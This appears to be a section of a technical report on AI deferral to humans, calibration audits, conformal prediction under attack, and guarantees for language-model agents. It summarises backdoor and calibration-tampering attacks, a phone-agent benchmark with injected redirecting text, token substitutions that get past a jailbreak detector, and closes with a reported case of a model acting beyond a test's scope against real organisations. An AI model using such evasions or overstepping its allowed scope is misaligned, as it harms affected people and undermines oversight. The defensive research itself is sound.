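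If the network has a separate score for "defer", the lender only has to add a large constant to that score. The hospital could use the same neurons to make its network defer on infants with low saturation. A verifier could prove that each network defers throughout its box, but neither proof would show that the network defers for a good reason. The hospital has to justify the deferral separately, with a clinical policy or evidence that clinicians judge these patients better than the network does.

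Adding a constant works less well if the router uses a confidence threshold. Suppose the score for "will repay" is 5 higher than the score for "won't repay", which gives a confidence of 99.3%. Adding 4.6 to the lower score reduces the confidence to about 60%. But the same change reverses the network's answer for another applicant in the box whose lead is only 3.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore developed a training method, called Mirage, that lowers confidence without changing the answers. They first train and calibrate a network normally. They then continue training with the usual loss outside the targeted region, and inside it with a loss that pulls the probabilities towards

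$$\kappa+\frac{1-\kappa}{K}\ \text{ for the true class},\qquad \frac{1-\kappa}{K}\ \text{ for each other class}.$$

With two classes and $\kappa=0.2$, the targets are 60% and 40%. The network still gives the right answer the higher probability, but a lender that requires 70% confidence would send the applicant to review. Without the extra weight ($\kappa=0$), accuracy in the targeted group of loan applicants fell from 93.6% to 51.3%, which an ordinary accuracy audit of that group would reveal.

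The table compares each network before and after the attack. The last two columns, in percentage points, measure how far confidence differs from accuracy.

| Task | Targeted group | Share of cases | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the group | Average calibration error | Error at the targeted confidence, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, credit score below 600, home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7% → 91.8% | 93.6% → 93.7% | 0.9 → 2.9 | 11.4 |
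| Income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0% → 84.9% | 76.3% → 76.3% | 1.1 → 2.3 | 9.2 |
| Age group from a photograph | White men | 22.9% | 56.9% → 57.0% | 61.7% → 61.8% | 6.7 → 17.3 | 32.9 |
| Photographs in 20 categories (CIFAR-100) | Willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0% → 83.9% | 92.0% → 92.2% | 6.6 → 18.2 | 58.5 |
| Artificial points in three classes | A rectangle within one class | 5.3% | 97.6% → 97.6% | 100% → 100% | 3.3 → 9.1 | 37.2 |

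Accuracy hardly changed in any of the five cases, so an audit that only counts errors would miss the attack.

### Auditing confidence without seeing the network

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 60% of the cases to which it gives 60% confidence. Mirage breaks this match, because the network is right about 94% of the targeted loan applicants while reporting a confidence of about 60%. To measure the mismatch, an auditor can sort $N$ reference cases into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence and compute the average calibration error,

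$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\big| .$$

The lender may refuse to reveal its network, and the auditor can't trust confidence scores that the lender could have invented. Rabanser and colleagues solve this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing anything else:

1. The lender commits to its network with a cryptographic code that fixes the weights but doesn't reveal them.
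2. For each reference case, the lender proves that the committed network produced the confidence score.
3. The protocol assigns the cases to bins and adds up confidence and correct answers, with the network's outputs still hidden from the auditor.
4. The auditor learns only whether the error in every bin is below an agreed tolerance.

On a laptop, this took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per loan application, or about an hour and 25 gigabytes for the 9,000 reference cases. For the network that estimates age, the researchers put the figures at 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per photograph, so its 4,741 reference photographs would take 18 days.

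The attack is easy to see in individual bins, but not always in the average error. Rabanser and colleagues suggest tolerating an average error of perhaps 1 to 3 points. At 3 points, the attacked loan and income networks would both pass, although their errors at the targeted confidence were 11.4 and 9.2 points. A network that nobody has tampered with can also have large errors in small bins. If a bin holds 20 cases and the true accuracy is 60%, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by 11 points, so a failed audit is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove abuse.

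The CIFAR-100 result may make detection look easier than it is. Willows were 1% of the images, so changing the model's confidence on them alone could have raised the average error by at most 2 points, but it rose by almost 12. The attack must also have changed the model's confidence on many other images, which a more careful attacker might avoid.

A lender could also hide the mismatch within a bin. Suppose the network reports 60% confidence for 100 targeted applicants and is right about 94 of them. If the lender makes it report the same confidence for 340 other applicants, and it is right about 170 of them, accuracy in the bin is $(94+170)/440=60\%$ and the bin looks calibrated. Checking calibration separately for each group would reveal this, but only if the auditor knew which groups to check.

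The reference data must include the targeted group. The attack became much harder to detect as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of that group from the data. A random sample of 10,000 of the hospital's patients would include only about 10 infants with low saturation, so the auditor should collect extra cases from any group that the network might treat unfairly. A lender can also use a weaker attack. With $\kappa=0.8$, the error at the targeted confidence for loans fell to 4.2 points. But the network's confidence for the targeted applicants was then about 90%, so a threshold high enough to catch them would also send many other applicants to review.

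Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a company that sees the audit data before committing to a model can tailor the model to pass. One of their attacks trains a decision tree on the audit cases with correct labels, surrounded by nearly identical cases with the label the company prefers. Such attacks produced models with over 99% accuracy in the audit and under 30% on new cases from the same distribution. A lender could probably prepare for a calibration audit in a similar way. To prevent this, the company must commit to a model before the auditor draws fresh cases. It must also prove that the committed model made each later decision, because otherwise it could switch models after the audit.

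Even a perfect calibration audit can't detect a lender that makes its network actually uncertain about a group, for example by collecting hardly any data on it, because the network's low confidence would match its low accuracy. The audit also doesn't cover a router that ignores confidence. In both cases, it helps to record what the network would have answered on deferred cases and compare its accuracy with the reviewers'. The institution should have to explain why it deferred if the network would have been right more often than the reviewers, and why it trained the network so poorly for a group if the network did badly on that group.

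### Attacks that overload the human reviewers

Outsiders can abuse deferral too. Montreuil and colleagues showed that an attacker can steer cases to a weak expert, but an attacker can also do damage by sending the experts too many cases. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied systems that run a verifier on each new input. These systems answer only if the verifier can prove that no small change to the input would alter the answer. Otherwise, they use a fallback, such as a human.

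The attack plants a backdoor during training, so that a small white square in the corner of an image makes the proof fail. An attacker who can only add training data inserts images with the square and random labels. The network then can't learn a stable answer for such images, and the gap between its class scores becomes too small for a proof. In one test with handwritten digits, the verifier succeeded on 88.3% of images with the square before the attack. Adding 0.5% poisoned images cut this to 8.9%, and adding 1% cut it to 3.5%. Images without the square were hardly affected, so ordinary tests would not reveal the backdoor.

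An attacker who controls training can do more damage. One network trained by such an attacker still classified 98.6% of the images with the square correctly, but the verifier couldn't prove any of those answers robust to changes of up to 5% of the brightness range, compared with about 95% without the attack. Lorenz and colleagues also tried three existing defences. Removing inactive neurons raised the verifier's success rate on images with the square from 15.6% to at most 38.0%, and the other two methods failed to detect the backdoor. Those two look for signs that a trigger pushes inputs towards one particular class, which this attack doesn't do.

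One of their examples is an app store that scans new apps for malware and sends uncertain ones to human reviewers. An attacker who hides the trigger in a popular software library could flood the reviewers with harmless apps and delay everyone's updates. Even a small attack would cause the same problem at the hospital. If an attacker made the network defer on a tenth of the patients it normally answers for, clinicians would receive 77 patients a day instead of 55. They can handle only 60, so the queue would grow by 17 a day, and the clinicians would probably make more errors as they tired.

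A proof of deferral on $R$ still holds under such an attack, because the attack only adds deferrals. A proof that the network answers throughout $A$ does limit the damage. It covers every input in $A$, including any that contain a trigger, so it rules out triggers that cause deferral there, even ones that tests on ordinary data would miss. If the attacker can also alter readings, the hospital needs to widen $A$ by the largest possible change, as it did with $R$. If 60% of patients are in $A$, the attacker can make the network defer on at most 40% of genuine patients, or about 110 a day. That is still nearly twice what the clinicians can handle, and the proof doesn't limit how many fake patients an attacker can add.

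Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, which few hospitals could afford. The network could instead defer less when the experts are busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system in which the penalty for deferring depends on how much work is already waiting. But an attacker could fill the queue until the network starts to answer cases it would normally hand over. The hospital would have to exempt the infants in $R$ from any adjustment for workload and reserve enough clinicians to see them even when the queue is full.

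## Combining verified deferral with statistical bounds

Neither a proof of deferral nor a bound on selected risk is enough by itself, so the hospital will want to combine them. It can do so in at least four ways, which differ in what the hospital proves and what it estimates from a sample.

| Combination | What the hospital proves | What the hospital estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the inputs | Deferral throughout $R$ | Selected risk outside $R$ |
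| Verified bounds inside calibration | How far a small change can move the network's scores | The cut-off for those scores |
| Certifying a random sample | How the system behaves around each sampled patient | The share of all patients for whom such a proof would succeed |
| Modelling the human | Deferral throughout $R$, and what follows from the model | The chances of delay and of a wrong decision |

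### Dividing the inputs

The simplest combination proves deferral where a mistake would do the most harm and bounds the error rate everywhere else:

1. Prove that the network defers throughout $R$, or install a rule that sends these patients to clinicians.
2. Freeze the whole system, including the rule.
3. Run the whole system on a fresh random sample of patients, and use the errors among those it answers to set the confidence threshold.

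The hospital can then claim that the network never answers for a patient in $R$ and that, with 95% confidence, at most 1% of its answers about other patients are wrong. Each year, the network makes no errors about the 100 infants, instead of up to 100. If the clinicians are wrong about 5% of these infants, as they are about other deferred patients, they make about five errors a year.

The limit on the system's total errors can rise slightly. If the network used to answer for all 100 infants, it now answers for 79,900 patients and makes at most 799 errors. The clinicians decide 20,100 cases and make 1,005 errors, so the limit rises from 1,800 to 1,804. The actual number of errors falls if the network was wrong about more than five of the infants.

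The third step has to use the combined system, because a threshold that passed the test without the rule may fail with it. Suppose the network makes 800 errors in 80,000 answers, which just meets the 1% limit. The hospital then adds all children under five to the region. The network had been answering for 20,000 of them, with only 40 errors. Without these cases, it makes 760 errors in 60,000 answers, and its selected risk rises to 1.27% because the removed cases had an error rate of only 0.2%.

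Dividing the inputs also helps with some shifts in the patient population. In the earlier example, an outbreak among infants with low saturation raised the network's selected risk from 0.9% to 2.0%. If these infants all go to clinicians, the selected risk is 0.78% with or without the outbreak. But during the outbreak the clinicians would see 1,000 of these infants instead of 100 and make about 50 errors instead of five, even if the extra work didn't tire them.

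The proof holds however the patient population shifts, but the bound on the other patients holds only for the population the hospital sampled. The weakest premise is that $R$ contains the patients whom a wrong answer would harm most. Only the average bound applies to a patient whom $R$ wrongly leaves out, such as the 13-month-old child described earlier.

### Verified bounds inside calibration

Tampering can invalidate a statistical bound even if the patients haven't changed. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses a verifier during calibration to account for such tampering.

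The starting point is ordinary conformal prediction, which gives each patient a set of possible categories. Let $f_y(x)$ be the probability the network assigns to category $y$, and let the score be $s(x,y)=1-f_y(x)$, so less probable categories score higher. The hospital computes the score of the correct category for each of $n$ calibration patients and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off $q$ is the score in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. A new patient's set contains every category with a score of at most $q$, and it includes the correct one with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

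An attacker can push the correct category's score above $q$. Jeary and colleagues offer two remedies. In the first, a verifier examines each new input $\tilde x$ and computes a lower limit $\underline{s}(\tilde x,y)$ on the score of every category throughout the perturbation ball around it. The set becomes

$$C_\epsilon(\tilde x)=\{y:\ \underline{s}(\tilde x,y)\leq q\}.$$

This works because the patient's true readings $x$ are in the ball, so the lower limit can't exceed the score at $x$. For the correct category, that score is at most $q$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

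The second remedy runs the verifier only on the calibration patients. For each patient, it computes an upper limit on the score of the correct category, and these worst-case scores give a higher cut-off. New patients then need no verification, but the hospital has to recalibrate to allow for larger changes.

As in Singh and colleagues' system, a set with more than one category can trigger deferral. Suppose $q$ is 0.6, so a category enters the set if the network gives it a probability of at least 0.4. For one patient, the network gives "routine" 0.70 and "urgent" 0.30. The ordinary set contains only "routine", so a system using that set answers. But if the verifier shows that a shift of up to 3 points in the saturation could raise "urgent" to 0.42, the robust set contains both categories, and a system using it defers. The system should also defer if the set is empty.

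With this rule, the system gives wrong answers for at most a share $\alpha$ of all patients, even under attack. As with conformal risk control, this limit allows a higher selected risk when the acceptance rate is lower, and an attacker can lower the acceptance rate by causing deferrals.

Jeary and colleagues tested both remedies on photographs. Their target coverage, the share of sets that include the correct label, was 90%. They used 4,500 calibration images and 5,000 test images, and repeated the test with 50 random splits. Each cell in the last three columns gives the coverage under attack and the average number of labels per set.

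| Images | Labels | Largest change | Ordinary sets | Verifier on each new image | Verifier on calibration images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.03 in total | 87.8%, 1.7 | 98.6%, 4.5 | 99.5%, 5.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.02 in total | 89.0%, 6.7 | 97.1%, 22.5 | 98.3%, 23.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0.02 in total | 88.6%, 38.2 | 95.8%, 72.5 | 96.5%, 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.001 per value | 87.2%, 1.7 | 94.7%, 2.3 | 93.1%, 2.3 |

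Both remedies restored the coverage, but the sets in the first three rows became two to three times as large or more. When sets average 4.5 labels out of ten, at least 38% of them contain more than one label, so a system that deferred on all of these would hand at least that share of images to a human. An older method based on random noise did worse, putting every label in every set.

The permitted changes are also tiny. In the first three rows, the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If they run from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.03 spread evenly alters each value by about 0.05% of the range, less than a seventh of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Attacks this small lowered ordinary coverage to only 1 to 3 percentage points below the target.

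Tampering reduced coverage more in a simulated game where the network predicts a range for the players' total reward from the starting state. When each input could change by up to 0.04, the coverage of the ordinary ranges fell to 74.5%. The two remedies raised it to 98.5% and 96.6%, but their ranges were 74% and 64% wider.

### Faster ways to bound the scores

The verifier took about 0.5 seconds per image for the CIFAR-10 network and 7.2 seconds for the larger CIFAR-100 network. Jeary and colleagues expect that, for large networks, exact verifiers will be too slow and approximate ones will give limits too loose to be useful.

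In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) avoid running a verifier by building the limit into the network. They constrain the weights so that the network's outputs can't change faster than its inputs. An input change of size $\epsilon$ can therefore move any score by at most $L\epsilon$, where $L$ is a known constant. If the hospital knew that each percentage point of saturation could change a score by at most 0.05, a 3-point shift could change it by at most 0.15. The cut-off would rise from 0.60 to 0.75, and the patient with a 0.30 probability of being urgent would again go to a clinician.

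On ImageNet, with 1,000 labels and changes of up to 0.02 in total, this method gave sets of 111 labels on average, with 97.4% coverage. It took 0.012 seconds per image, while the competing method, which uses random noise, took 7.9 seconds and put all 1,000 labels in every set. Even 111 labels would be far too many for a system that defers whenever it can't settle on one. The faster method also requires a specially built network and limits only the total change, not the largest change to any single input. It also needs $L$ to be calculated correctly, and an error in this kind of calculation caused the false robustness certificates described earlier.

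Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, don't need access to the weights at all. Their method adds random noise to an input many times and asks how often the network still finds a label plausible:

1. Fix a share $p$, such as 60%.
2. Set a score threshold so that, for at least 90% of the calibration cases (with a small correction for sample size), the correct label passes it in at least a share $p$ of the noisy copies.
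3. Calculate how low that share could fall under the largest permitted change.
4. For a new input, include every label that passes the threshold in at least this reduced share of copies.

For ordinary bell-shaped noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and changes of total size up to $r$, the reduced share is

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $p=60\%$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $r=0.25$, it is about 40%. The formula doesn't mention the network or the input, so one calculation covers every case, whereas earlier methods needed at least one for each calibration or test case.

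Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's method needed about 150 noisy copies per image on CIFAR-10, where earlier methods needed thousands. For input changes of 0.02, they report prediction sets half the size of those from Jeary and colleagues. But the system estimates each share from a limited number of copies, so it must allow for sampling error in the calibration cases and in every new case. The guarantee also covers only the system that averages over noisy copies, not the network on its own.

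In *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025) make the classifier abstain directly instead of building sets. They measure how far apart training examples of the same class are in the network's internal features and fit a statistical model to the largest of these distances. The system abstains if an input is so far from the training examples of its predicted class that, under this model, only a fraction $\tau$ of such distances would be larger.

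Their theorem concerns an altered training example that the network moves from class $c$ to class $c'$. Let $a$ be the distance at which the system abstains, let $b$ be a distance that pairs of examples from the two classes exceed with probability $1-\tau$, and suppose the internal features change at most $K$ times as fast as the input. With probability at least $1-\tau$, the system then abstains unless the alteration is at least

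$$\frac{b-a}{K}.$$

If $a=2$, $b=5$ and $K=1$, an attacker needs a change of at least 3. If the classes overlap, $b$ may be smaller than $a$, and the theorem then gives no protection. Atienza and colleagues raise this possibility. The theorem also starts from a training example, whereas the hospital's attacker would alter the readings of a new patient.

The conformal methods all assume that the unaltered readings of new patients come from the same population as the calibration sample, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. The methods protect only against shifts that move each input by a limited amount. They don't cover a new virus that changes the correct category while the readings stay the same, however large the perturbation ball. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski say that researchers have not yet linked this kind of robustness to distribution shift.

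Even without a shift, the guarantee is only an average, so the hospital would still need to defer on $R$ separately.

### Certifying a random sample

The hospital can also use a verifier to measure how often its system withstands tampering. It randomly selects patients whose correct categories are known. For each patient, it uses the verifier to try to prove that the system either defers or gives the right answer throughout the perturbation ball around the patient's readings. It counts both counterexamples and timeouts as failures.

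Suppose the verifier succeeds for 960 of 1,000 patients. The binomial equation then lets the hospital claim with 95% confidence that a proof would succeed for at least 94.8% of patients from the same population. The share of patients whom no attack could affect may be higher, since some of the 40 failures may be timeouts on such patients.

Each of the 960 proofs covers every point in one ball, but the 94.8% still describes a population. A new patient may be outside all 960 balls, and the patients without a proof could include every infant in $R$. To learn about one new patient, the hospital would have to run the verifier on that patient's readings, and even then it could prove only that the system defers, not that an answer is right.

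Massena and colleagues use a similar method to audit ordinary conformal sets under attack. After fixing the cut-off, they take a separate evaluation sample and find the labels that remain in each case's set whatever the attacker does. The share of cases in which the correct label is among them gives a lower bound on coverage under attack. They require a separate sample because they found an overfitting mistake in the guarantees that two earlier papers gave for this kind of audit.

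Their bound holds for all sizes of attack at once, so the hospital wouldn't need to guess how far an attacker can shift a reading. To cover every size, the method divides $\delta$ by $2m-2$, where $m$ is the number of evaluation cases. Suppose an attack of some size can remove the correct label from the set in 10% of 5,000 cases. If the hospital had fixed this size in advance, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 10.7%. When the bound has to hold for all sizes, it is about 12%, which seems a reasonable increase.

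Bensalem and colleagues propose a different two-step method. Their system records the network's internal features for past cases, groups similar cases and draws a box around each group in feature space. A box is positive if the network handled its cases correctly and negative if it didn't. A monitor accepts the network's decision on a new input in a positive box and rejects it in a negative one. The first step bounds the error rate in each box, and the second bounds the chance that a future input falls outside the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two bounds to future work.

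If the system defers on everything outside the positive boxes, its selected risk is a weighted average of the error rates in those boxes, so it can't exceed the highest of them. But the hospital would need fresh cases to bound those rates, because the method builds the boxes from the recorded cases. With 20 positive boxes, it would need about 600 error-free cases in each, or 12,000 in total, to show with 95% confidence that no box's error rate exceeds 1%. For one fixed system without boxes, 300 error-free cases would be enough to support the same limit.

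The extra cases give some protection against shift. The 1% limit holds in every box, so it still holds if some boxes become more common and others rarer. It can fail if the patients within a box change, or if patients with a new disease produce internal features that land in a positive box. A verifier might be able to prove that the network gives the same answer throughout a box, but that wouldn't remove the need for statistics, because the box may contain patients of both categories and only data can show for how many of them the answer is correct.

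The weakest premise is again that future patients resemble the 1,000 sampled patients. The 960 proofs remain true however the patient population changes, but the 94.8% bound may not hold. If an outbreak brings in many patients near the boundary between "urgent" and "routine", the verifier will probably succeed less often.

### A verified network and a model of the human

None of these combinations covers what happens after the clinician receives the case. To make a claim about the infant's outcome, the hospital has to add a model of the clinicians to its proof of deferral.

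Suppose that in any 10-minute period a clinician has an 80% chance of reaching a waiting infant, and that an infant who waits longer than 30 minutes comes to serious harm. The chance of such a delay is $0.2^3=0.8\%$. If clinicians who arrive in time are right in 95% of cases, the chance of a bad outcome is

$$1-0.992\times 0.95\approx 5.8\%,$$

or about six of the 100 infants a year.

This is a small discrete-time Markov chain, which is a list of situations with a fixed probability for each move from one to another. For larger chains, a program called a probabilistic model checker can calculate the chance of reaching a bad situation. The result follows from the model's probabilities, but the hospital has to estimate those. If it based the 80% on 100 past periods, the 95% lower bound would be about 72%, and the chance of a harmful delay could be as high as 2.1%.

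The Safe-SCAD project applied this approach to cars that share control with a driver. People find it hard to stay alert while supervising automation, and accidents have involved both ordinary drivers and professional safety drivers. In the project's design, a neural network uses biometric and vehicle sensor data to estimate how attentive the driver is. A controller then decides when to alert the driver or change the car's speed.

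The researchers built the controller with a probabilistic model checker, so their proof covers its behavior within a model. The proof assumes particular values for how often the network misjudges the driver and how likely an alert is to restore the driver's attention. If drivers learn to ignore the alerts, the proof still holds for the model but no longer applies to the car.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes how to build such a model for systems that use a neural network to perceive their surroundings. Engineers replace the sensor and the network with a table, estimated from recorded data, that gives the probability of each network output for each true state. In a car, for example, the table might show that the network classifies a distracted driver as attentive 10% of the time. Engineers then combine the table with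 models of the controller and the machine's movements to get a Markov chain with a marked error state.

Average error rates can mislead if the network and the human tend to fail on the same cases. Bensalem and colleagues advise using an overall error rate for the network only if its failures don't correlate with those of other components, and using guarantees for individual inputs otherwise. The wildlife photograph experiment described earlier suggests that such correlation matters for deferral, since people also did worse on the images that the network got wrong.

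The weakest premise is that the estimated probabilities describe the clinicians or drivers who will actually receive the cases. The estimates no longer hold when conditions change, and averaging over different conditions can understate the risk. Suppose the chance of reaching an infant within 10 minutes is 80% in normal weeks and 50% during outbreaks, which make up a tenth of the year. The yearly average is 77%, and a model using that figure gives a 1.2% risk of a harmful delay. The true risk is 0.8% in normal weeks and 12.5% in outbreaks. This averages 2.0% if the same number of infants arrive each week, and more if an outbreak among infants increases arrivals.

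*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* addresses this problem by estimating a separate table for each environmental condition. The hospital could likewise model normal weeks and outbreaks separately, but it would need data from an earlier outbreak or a realistic exercise. It would also have no model for a condition that nobody had listed.

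## Applying the guarantees to language models and AI agents

The hospital's network takes four numbers and chooses between two answers. A large language model takes text and generates more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An AI agent uses such a model to take actions, such as sending a message or paying a bill. For an agent, each proposed action is a case, and deferral means asking a person before carrying it out.

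### Limiting harmful actions on a phone

*CORA* (Feng, Du et al., 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A model called the Guardian gives each proposed action a risk score $s$ between 0 and 1, based on the action, the user's goal and the current screen. The system carries out the action if $s$ is at most a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to ask the user, make the agent reconsider or stop.

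The loss is 1 if a step is both harmful and carried out, and 0 otherwise. Conformal risk control picks the highest threshold $\tau$ allowed by the risk limit $\alpha$. If the steps are exchangeable, the probability that the next proposed step is both harmful and carried out is at most $\alpha$. With 1,075 calibration steps and a 5% limit, the threshold may let through at most 52 harmful calibration steps.

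As at the hospital, the limit applies to a share of *all* cases, which here means all proposed steps. Feng and colleagues also write that a 1% limit keeps harmful actions to 1% of autonomous ones, but that doesn't follow from a limit on the share of all steps.

Their benchmark has 150 tasks in which something can go wrong, across 29 apps. In a third of these tasks, the user asks for something harmful. In another third, the screen shows text meant to redirect the agent, and in the rest, the agent is prone to making a mistake of its own. CORA carried out 79.8% of the steps in these tasks. The harmful actions it carried out made up 4.37% of all steps and 5.34% of the steps it carried out.

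The guarantee doesn't cover the 4.37%, which is a test result. Feng and colleagues deliberately kept the benchmark tasks unlike the calibration data, so the two aren't exchangeable. AutoGLM, the agent CORA builds on, had a lower rate by itself (3.58%), but it carried out far fewer steps. That comparison is also doubtful, because for GPT-5 mini the paper reports a lower harmful share among executed steps (0.34%) than among all steps (0.40%), which is impossible under its own definitions.

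The calibration covers only what the threshold lets through, so a designer who adds a second model has to calibrate the two together. In a test on 1,075 held-out steps with a 5% limit, the calibrated threshold let through 90.0% of steps, and 2.42% of all steps were harmful and carried out. A second test used the same threshold but apparently also counted the Diagnostician's decisions, and the figures were 93.3% and 5.67%. If both tests used the same steps, the Diagnostician released about 36 more actions, of which about 35 were harmful.

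The measured rates also depend on who decides what counts as harm. For large-scale testing, Feng and colleagues use another language model as the judge, and for two of the three kinds of task they instruct it to answer "no" when in doubt. The judge evaluates each step separately, so it would probably miss harm that builds up over several steps that each look harmless.

### Dependence between steps

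Neighbouring steps share a user, a goal and often an app, so one misunderstanding can lead to several harmful actions in a row. Feng and colleagues therefore never split an episode, or a group of episodes built from the same template, across their training, calibration and test sets. This keeps near-copies of test steps out of the calibration data, but the method still counts every step as a separate observation.

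The reported running times suggest about five steps per episode, so the 1,075 steps would come from only about 200 episodes. A safer method would treat each episode as one case, with the loss being the share of its steps that were both harmful and carried out. The imaginary worst case that conformal risk control includes would then add about 0.5 percentage points to the estimated risk instead of 0.1, but only the episodes, not the individual steps, would have to be exchangeable.

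Dependence between steps also affects how many tasks go wrong. If 5% of steps are harmful and carried out, a five-step task contains 0.25 such actions on average, however the steps are related. Those actions could be spread across 25% of tasks, with one in each, or concentrated in 5% of tasks, with five in each. A user who cares about whole tasks needs a limit per task, especially for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

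### Deferral when a language model reads the case

A language model that only classifies or answers questions is closer to the hospital's network. The statistical methods need a score and labelled cases, whatever the model's size. Two 2026 studies covered earlier in this report work this way. Salem and colleagues set group thresholds for multiple-choice questions, and the other study's pipeline uses Lean to judge mathematical answers.

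A poor confidence score usually makes a model defer more cases. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, tested a 13-billion-parameter model that looks for narrowing of the spine in written MRI reports and defers doubtful cases. They compared the probability the model states in its answer with one that a small classifier computes from the model's internal values. On 540 test cases, the average calibration error was 27 percentage points for the stated probabilities and 1 point for the classifier's. A threshold on either score can still have a valid bound, because the bound depends on counted errors.

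In a pilot study, 20 people judged the 30 reports the model was least sure about. Each participant became more accurate after reading the model's reasons for and against a diagnosis. But participants saw these reasons only when they disagreed with the model, so those who shared its mistakes had no chance to correct them. The study gives no finite-sample guarantee.

### Regions of text

Verification is much harder to carry over. Suppose the hospital has an agent that manages patients' records, and wants it to ask a clinician before acting on any request to delete one. Such requests can't be described by a range of measurements. "Delete her file" and "make sure nobody can find those notes again" both ask for a deletion but have no words in common, and adding one word to "delete the file" gives "don't delete the file", which means the opposite.

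A verifier also can't check every possible message, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ messages of 20 tokens. It could check a limited set of substitutions, such as five alternatives for each of ten words, which gives about 10 million messages. But the proof wouldn't cover a request phrased in a way that isn't in that set.

Language models are also far larger than the networks that verifiers can handle. CORA's Guardian builds on a model with 9 billion parameters, which is small for a current language model but about 65 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition has. Most language models also multiply their internal values by one another, which is harder to bound than ReLU. Each token a model generates becomes part of its next input, so a verifier has to follow a growing number of possible continuations.

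### A certified detector and what its guarantee means in words

Verification methods can avoid describing regions of text by working with the numbers inside the model. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) certifies a small classifier over balls of embedding sequences. Each ball contains every sequence in which no number differs from the original by more than $\delta$.

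The classifier reads one embedding $u_t$ at a time and updates a short list of numbers, its state:

$$x_t=Ax_{t-1}+Bu_t .$$

A weighted sum of the last state and the last embedding gives the score. If $r_t$ is the most that any number in the state can move when the embeddings move by up to $\delta$, then

$$r_t\leq\lVert A\rVert\,r_{t-1}+\delta\lVert B\rVert,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the matrix. If $\lVert A\rVert<1$, each step shrinks the effect of earlier changes, and $r_t$ never exceeds $\delta\lVert B\rVert/(1-\lVert A\rVert)$. For a state with one number, $B=1$ and $\delta=0.001$, the limit is 0.01 when $A=0.9$. When $A=1.1$, the possible change grows to about 4.4 after 64 tokens.

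Thapliyal trained the classifier to sort online comments into toxic and non-toxic, once with a penalty that pushes $\lVert A\rVert$ below 1 and once without it. The table shows the share of correctly classified comments for which no change within the ball can alter the answer.

| Largest change $\delta$ | All comments, no penalty | All comments, with penalty | Toxic comments, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
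| 0.0001 | 41.0% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| 0.0005 | 9.7% | 36.9% | 23.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.3% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| 0.002 | 0% | 12.7% | 5.9% |

At $\delta=0.0001$, such a ball probably contains nothing a user could type except the original comment, since dropping a letter from a word typically moves its embedding by much more than that. The ball reaches the closest synonyms only at about $\delta=0.001$, where the certificate covers fewer than one toxic comment in eight. Thapliyal warns that these comparisons are rough because they measure single words in isolation.

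The proof also doesn't cover the jailbreak detector in the paper's title. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety training. The detector is a larger, nonlinear classifier with 54,049 parameters, and its input is the embeddings of a language model with 130 million parameters. It caught all the test prompts in six families of known attacks. But when an attacker replaced up to ten tokens, each with one of the 15 most similar tokens, 28 of 30 direct requests got past it. An attacker with access to the detector's weights got all 30 past it.

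A simpler detector, which applies a linear formula to the prompt's average embedding, separated harmful from harmless prompts at least as well. This kind of detector can be certified, although Thapliyal writes that it can't. If the formula has weights $w_i$, changing each number in the average embedding by up to $\delta$ moves the score by at most $\delta\sum_i|w_i|$. The resulting ball would also contain few or no other prompts that a user could type.

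### Why a capable agent strains both guarantees

An agent's actions affect which cases it meets next. CORA's training data came from agents that ran without its gate. When the gate makes an agent reconsider an action, the agent tries something else and reaches screens that may be rare in that data. Apps also change. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, studied systems that rank options, such as film recommenders, and found that abstention worked well when the system merely lacked data. When tastes had changed over time, abstaining based on the number of past observations was no more reliable than abstaining at random, because a stricter threshold lowered accuracy just as often in both cases. Similarly, after an app is redesigned, having used it many times may be a poor reason for an agent to act without asking.

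An agent may even reach cases that lie outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

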